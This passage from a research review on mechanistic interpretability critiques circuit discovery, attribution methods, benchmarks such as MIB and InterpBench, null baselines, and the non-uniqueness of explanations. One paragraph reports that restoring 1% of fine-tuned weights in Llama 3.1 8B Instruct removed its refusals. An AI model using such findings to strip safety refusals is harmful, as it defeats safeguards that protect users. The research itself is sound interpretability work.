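The autoencoders did well on the usual measures of separation. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe kept improving noticeably as features were added, until it had at least ten. Mueller, Lee and colleagues then changed individual features to see whether only the intended concept would change in the model. Several concepts often changed, even though the features hardly interacted with each other.

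This is direct evidence that a feature can detect a concept cleanly and still be a poor way to control it. But the side effects don't necessarily mean that the method selected the wrong feature, because the labels describe only the sentences, and the model itself may connect sentiment with subject area.

### Every connection in a model of fly vision

If a network is small enough, a researcher can measure the effect of every connection. Dhawan (2026) did this in *FlyHack* for a model of motion vision in the fruit fly. The model's wiring follows an anatomical map of the fly's visual system, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in films. It has 604 classes of connection, each from one type of cell to another.

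Dhawan removed each class in turn from ten trained versions of the model and measured the share of the response that was lost:

$$e_j=\frac{M-M_{\setminus j}}{M}.$$

$M$ is the strength of the model's response to a moving pattern, and $M_{\setminus j}$ is the strength without connection $j$. Removing a connection could mean replacing its signal with zero or with its average on other films. The table compares the measured effects with the scores from two attribution methods, averaged over two kinds of response:

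| Method | Scores calculated for | Effects measured with | AUROC for the 20 most important | Rank correlation over all 604 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Average | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Edge attribution patching | Average | Average | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Average | 0.92 | 0.06 |
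| Integrated gradients | Average | Average | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The scores placed the important connections near the top even when they were calculated for the wrong replacement, but the agreement over all connections almost disappeared. Noise among connections with tiny effects was not the only cause, because the agreement also dropped among the roughly 100 most important connections. For edge attribution patching, the rank correlation among these fell from 0.78 with the right replacement to 0.13 with the wrong one.

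Dhawan concludes that the sizes of the scores are meaningful only for the intervention they were built for. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

A ranking can also have a high AUROC despite many mistakes at the top. The best combination in the table put only about 13 of the 20 most important connections in its own top 20.

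Knowing the effect of each connection on its own still didn't reveal a working circuit. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set all the others to zero, and checked whether the model still gave roughly the right response to at least six of eight films. When connections were ranked by their true individual effects, a median of 320 of the 604 were needed to pass this test. The same problem arose with the review "excellent, not boring", where the word whose removal did the most damage was useless alone.

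When Dhawan replaced each missing signal with its average on the same film, much smaller sets of connections seemed to work. A search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output. The replacement signals themselves had supplied information about the film. The same thing could happen in a language model if a tester replaced internal values with averages from the prompt being studied.

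### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the main shared test for ordinary language models. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks including indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

Its circuit track asks for a ranking of the model's components or connections. The testers keep a certain share of them and give all the others the values they have on a contrasting prompt with a different answer. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the contrasting one. The benchmark calls the following ratio faithfulness:

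$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. Two scores summarise the ratio over circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

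A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) means the method found components that favour the right answer. A circuit-model distance (CMD) near zero means the circuits favour the right answer about as strongly as the full model does. On indirect object identification, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.04 or less in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

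CPR scores have risen quickly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which a combination of four methods raised the CPR for GPT-2 on indirect object identification to 2.43, from 1.85 for one of the strongest earlier methods. In 2026, Matryoshka Attribution took first place with an average CPR of 5.6 over all tasks and models, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

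Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score $s_H$ for each component $H$. Each training step draws a random number $k$ of components to keep and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_H+c_k)}},\qquad \sum_H\alpha_H=k.$$

The constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. Each component's value is then a weighted average of its ordinary value, with weight $\alpha_H$, and its value from the contrasting prompt, with weight $1 - \alpha_H$. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. A larger $k$ raises every weight, so each circuit fits inside the next larger one. Training on all sizes at once also accounts for how components work together, unlike measuring them one at a time.

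A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits, on average, moved the preference for the right answer more than five times as far as the full model, which has a ratio of 1. They probably do this by leaving out components that work against the answer. The same circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, much worse than random ones, so the high CPR shouldn't be read as a sign that they describe the model accurately. It shows that the method is very good at finding components that support an answer, which is what CPR rewards.

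Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR, because the ratio has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the average. They propose a measure based on how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, which can't exceed 1 and gives small circuits more weight. Their method also did well on this measure.

Another test used the method to find which of the weights altered by fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed refusals, while the model kept its other abilities. This supports the claim that refusal depends on those weights, though restoring other sets of weights might also have removed refusals.

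### Targets that are partly hypotheses

The benchmark's other track asks for a causal variable, such as the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question. Entrants submit a map of the hidden state and the coordinates that are supposed to contain the variable. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer:

| Variable | Whole vector | Distributed alignment search | Best entry in the 2025 competition |
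|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Continent of a city | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45% | 65% | 65% |

Nobody knows whether Llama contains these variables. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues describe their algorithms as hypotheses and say that the carry variable may not exist in the models. If the variable doesn't exist, a low score is the correct result, and an entrant who raises the score has made the method worse.

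In the carry-one search described earlier, a more flexible map probably built the variable instead of finding it. Arad and colleagues raise a similar concern about the non-linear entries in their competition and ask for more controls.

The hypothesis about multiple-choice questions may also be too simple. It assumes that the model stores the position of the answer and then fetches the word there, but models often combine position with other ways of retrieving an entity. With only four choices, position alone may predict the outcome of most swaps. The track also excludes every example the model got wrong, so a good score is not evidence about how errors arise.

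The circuit track also implicitly assumes that a circuit is correct if it reproduces the model's preference under one kind of replacement, because there is no known circuit to compare it with. The benchmark therefore includes a model built like those in InterpBench, with a known circuit for indirect object identification. On this model, replacing each connection in turn and measuring the exact effect gave an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Faster approximations scored between 0.71 and 0.81.

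It seems odd that an approximation beat the exact calculation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they ran the exact method on too few examples, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together. The result comes from one built model, so it isn't strong evidence against exact patching. But it does show that the connections with the largest individual effects, which Dhawan measured attribution methods against, are a different target from the connections in the circuit, which InterpBench uses.

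### From built models to trained ones

Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues go further, claiming that methods which fail on InterpBench's small models will not give faithful results on the most advanced ones. That claim seems too strong, because the InterpBench models have unusually small gradients. Exact patching is also a counterexample. It had one of the best CMD scores for GPT-2 on indirect object identification (0.02), but scored worse than chance on the InterpBench model built for the same task.

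Success on built models is also hard to extend to language models, because most built models perform a single task, while a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate sparse autoencoders because their models have too few features for the results to mean much.

InterpBench's training procedure also leaves its models with few duplicate copies of variables, which are common in other trained models. If a network kept a second copy of a variable, swapping the first might not change its answer, and training would penalise that. A method that relies on each variable having one location could therefore do very well on InterpBench and fail on Llama.

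The evidence would be stronger if the built models were designed around the question a researcher has about the trained one. To study how a model finds "Ann", someone could train one network to follow the positional program and another to follow the lexical one, with the same architecture and prompts. A third network could combine the two, since trained models often do. A researcher who doesn't know which network is which should be able to tell all three apart using a binding method. If they can't, the method's results on a trained model would be weak evidence of how that model finds "Ann".

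## Repeating the analysis under other settings and other explanations

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained language model to compare theirs with. They can still check whether a different explanation would pass the same tests, and whether another analyst using other reasonable settings would reach the same conclusion. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests applied.

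### Two nodes that each pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a very small network whose explanation is not identifiable. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\lor B.$$

A researcher looking for the circuit has four candidates: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, both or neither. The usual test of faithfulness sets every node outside the candidate to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The table shows the outputs in that test and in two further ones:

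| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, $A$ set to 1 | Input 0, $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four candidates match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between "only $A$" and "only $B$", and no other preference that treats the two nodes alike can break it, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Preferring the smallest circuit also rules out "$A$ and $B$", the only candidate that matches the network in every column.

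Intervening on single nodes settles the question. If the researcher sets $B$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit "only $A$" outputs 0 because $B$ is switched off in it. This is an interchange intervention, since 1 is the value $B$ has on the other input.

The paper scores a candidate $e$ by its average error over a mix of tests $\mu$:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\,S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

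where $q(N)$ is the network's output in test $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the candidate's prediction and $D$ measures the difference. If half the inputs are 0 and a quarter of the tests set $B$ to 1, "only $A$" has an error of at least 1/8, while "$A$ and $B$" has none.

The researcher needs to compare predictions, not just look for large effects. When the input is 1, setting $A$ to 0 doesn't change the full network's output, because $B$ still supplies the 1. Setting $B$ to 0 doesn't change it either, so someone who looked only for a drop would conclude that neither node matters. But "only $A$" predicts that the output will fall to 0 when $A$ is set to 0, so that run also counts against it.

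Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. The tests to add were obvious in the example, but finding them is an unsolved problem in a large network, where a spare pathway may be active on only some prompts.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND, that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

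They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its variables. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place one or the other in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one way for each.

The paper calls two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is broad enough to make "only $A$" and "only $B$" incompatible, although together they correctly explain the OR network. The counts therefore show how little the criteria rule out, but are weaker evidence of how deeply the surviving explanations disagree.

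The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

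These networks are very different from language models. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about larger networks.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If several circuits all let a researcher predict and control a model, any of them may be good enough. In the same way, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues made a similar point in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues about misleading subspaces.

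*CircuitSteer* (2026) finds a circuit in Gemma-2-2B and turns it into vectors that change the model's behaviour. When the researchers repeated the search with new examples, the circuits shared only 58% to 77% of their edges, depending on the behaviour. (An edge is a connection between two components, and the overlap here and below is the number of shared edges divided by the number that occur in either circuit.) The vectors were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, and so were their effects on behaviour. The vectors average over many features, so it makes little difference which edges are in the circuit.

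I think this reply is right about the tests. "Only $A$" and "only $B$" predict the output equally well on ordinary inputs, but neither helps someone who wants to stop the network from outputting 1, since deleting either node alone has no effect. So a researcher who treats two explanations as equivalent has to show that they are equivalent for the intended use. When several explanations remain, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set. For the OR network and the usual test, that means reporting that either pathway is enough.

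### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search learns which edges to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

On indirect object identification, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate, and they shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance.

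Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. A researcher who only changed the seed would therefore underestimate how different equally accurate circuits can be.

Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid realisation among many, and that no component is indispensable. Their evidence for many circuits is good, and they found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, but their evidence against a common core is weaker. When they removed one of the two circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though the other circuit scores 100% by itself and lost only the 96 edges that the two share. So either the shared edges are important or the edges outside the other circuit interfere with it. Either way, the two circuits are not spare copies of each other like $A$ and $B$.

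They also identified three edges without which the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They answer correctly that such circuits exist if one treats the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, but the claim was about the whole task.

### Testing against a random network

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some of the salmon's brain regions appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

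The paper's proposal is to do the same to interpretability methods on purpose. The researcher runs the whole analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. Let $T$ be the score on the real network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores on $B$ random ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 0.048.

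*Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks in each case. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, and a probe can use it to detect sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers.

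The last experiment decoded the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers did better, clearly so by the end of the network. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Randomising one block of layers as a baseline tests whether a result depends on that block. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in any data. Several of these baselines need at most one extra run of the model, and none requires retraining it.

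A null test removes some false discoveries, but it does not make an explanation identifiable, because "only $A$" and "only $B$" would both do much better than circuits in a random network. The test can also miss the parasite features that a trained search may build.

### One circuit with many scores

Changing how a circuit is tested can also change the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and the wrong name.

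Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole components. Testing it edge by edge, at the token positions they specified, gave a median score well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only the specified ones. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

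The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both in the circuit. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. In the real data, dividing first also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

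Miller and colleagues then examined a letter-counting network compiled with Tracr, whose mechanism is known. One edge passes the token positions to an attention head, and these positions are the same for every prompt. If the researcher replaces the edge's value with zeros, the positions are lost and the network fails. If the researcher replaces it with the value from another prompt, nothing changes. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt.

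An earlier study searched for circuits by replacing activations with those from other prompts, but graded the results against the circuit needed when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the search and the grading, all three search methods from that study recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name is correct. Two researchers can report different scores and both be right, provided each says which of these tasks the circuit performs.

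### 15,840 analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines what happens when many such choices vary together. Its motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documentation is of little use if a second analyst would write something incompatible with it.

The study tried every combination of options for seven choices: the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the source of the replacement values, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. The study again used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit passed the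 threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give claim $c$, the share of pairs with different claims is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

$F$ was 73.2%. The most common claim, that the behaviour is in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, that it is in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes filing a claim only if its most common version reaches a share fixed in advance, and even the loosest standard in the plan was 80%.

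The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. This figure overstates how much the circuits differ, because they ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000. If a 10-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.1%. Based on the published counts, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller in about 47% of pairs, so their overlap cannot exceed 4%, whichever edges they contain.

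Mahale is open about the effect of size on the claims and ran several controls:

| What was held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Circuit size, random circuits instead of discovered ones | 42.3% |

Discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of equal size, so the search finds something that random selection does not. The best single figure for disagreement about where the behaviour lies is 27.1%, but it averages over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same claim, but so did random circuits of that size. Circuits with only 10 edges account for about 87% of the disagreements behind the 27.5% figure. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between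 two names, so an analyst who checked accuracy would have rejected most of them.

The disagreement also occurs among useful circuits. At every size from 50 to 2,000 edges, claims differed in 43% to 58% of pairs.

Mahale also considered whether the circuits might be different pieces of the same mechanism. If so, they should get the same prompts right. Their agreement was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it would be more convincing if the comparison included only circuits that perform the task well.

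The study covers one model and one task, and the result depends on the program that turns circuits into claims. Other ways of dividing circuits by size gave values of $F$ between 70% and 77%. Leaving size out of the claim and letting it vary gave 57%. Mahale registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it by 12 August 2026.

### Tests on larger models

By late 2026, researchers had run some of these tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The results look contradictory unless one considers the random seed separately from the other settings.

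Changing the seed has little effect on the results. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between seeds across twelve combinations of model and task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied models of up to 4 billion parameters, found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 even when the examples changed as well. Likewise, in Mahale's grid, fixing the seed reduced $F$ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

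The choice of method and ablation matters much more. In *CircuitKIT*, every circuit scored at least 0.91 when the researchers replaced the components outside it with values from another prompt. When they used zeros instead, scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2. Every circuit still scored higher than a random circuit of the same size.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them and changed the settings, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They found substantial instability in nearly every case. Some of this instability comes from the model itself. When they calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 for each prompt, the effects varied widely between prompts of the same type. Averaging over prompts hides this variation, and applying a cut-off then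 turns small changes in the average into different circuits.

The most thorough study of models in this range is Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks. They built circuits out of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and, separately, out of single neurons. They then tested whether the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and whether removing a task's circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. With one discovery method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the results were:

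| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, removing the component circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, so the circuits pass the usual test. But removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage. The circuits therefore mostly contain parts that the model needs for every task, which a comparison with random components can't reveal.

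Li and Subramani also compared two discovery methods on the same task. The component circuits found by the two methods overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits found by the same method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The main results held when Li and Subramani replaced components with averages instead of zeros.

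Most other tests have used small models. Counting every explanation is possible only in tiny networks. Chen and colleagues searched for non-overlapping circuits in models no larger than Pythia-160M, and Mahale's full grid covers only GPT-2 small. However, Sutter and colleagues ran the nonsense control for trained searches on the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

### A procedure for reporting

The steps below combine these papers' recommendations with what their results suggest. They apply to studies of token attribution and binding as well as circuits.

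1. Before the main analysis, write down the claim, the settings and the kinds of explanation under consideration. If the claim will be a sentence such as "the early layers do this", also write down the rule that turns a result into that sentence. A researcher who picks the rule afterwards can make almost any set of results agree.

2. List the other settings that a competent analyst might defend, and run a random sample of their combinations. Changing one setting at a time is cheaper but can miss the main problem. In Mahale's data, the combination of ablation type and replacement source explained 79% of the variance in circuit size. Report every run, including those that crashed or found nothing.

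3. Resample the prompts and paraphrase them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that exchanging examples for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a discovery method with guaranteed stability. Resampling can reuse stored activations, so it costs little.

4. Add baselines that match the claim. Random parts of equal size test whether the chosen parts matter at all, a randomised network tests whether training produced the result, and the circuit for an unrelated task tests whether the result is specific. A claim that a circuit is "for" a task needs the last of these most, and few studies include it.

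5. Look for a rival explanation that passes the same tests, for example by penalising overlap with the one already found. If there is one, look for an intervention on which the two make different predictions. If nobody can find such an intervention, report both.

6. State which result would refute the claim.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last step. A translation model has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might respond to either the profession or the gender, and more data of the same kind would not show which. Testing the model on sentences about men with other jobs would. If the neuron is active for those sentences too, the claim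 that the model infers gender from the profession fails.

For "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a researcher might claim that the vector at the last position holds the number of the clause containing the answer. If so, copying in the vector from a prompt with the clauses reversed should make the model answer "Pete". The researcher could decide in advance to give up the claim if this happens in fewer than, say, 80% of prompts under any sampled setting. By that standard, the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would have refuted the claim for clauses in the middle of a twenty-clause list.
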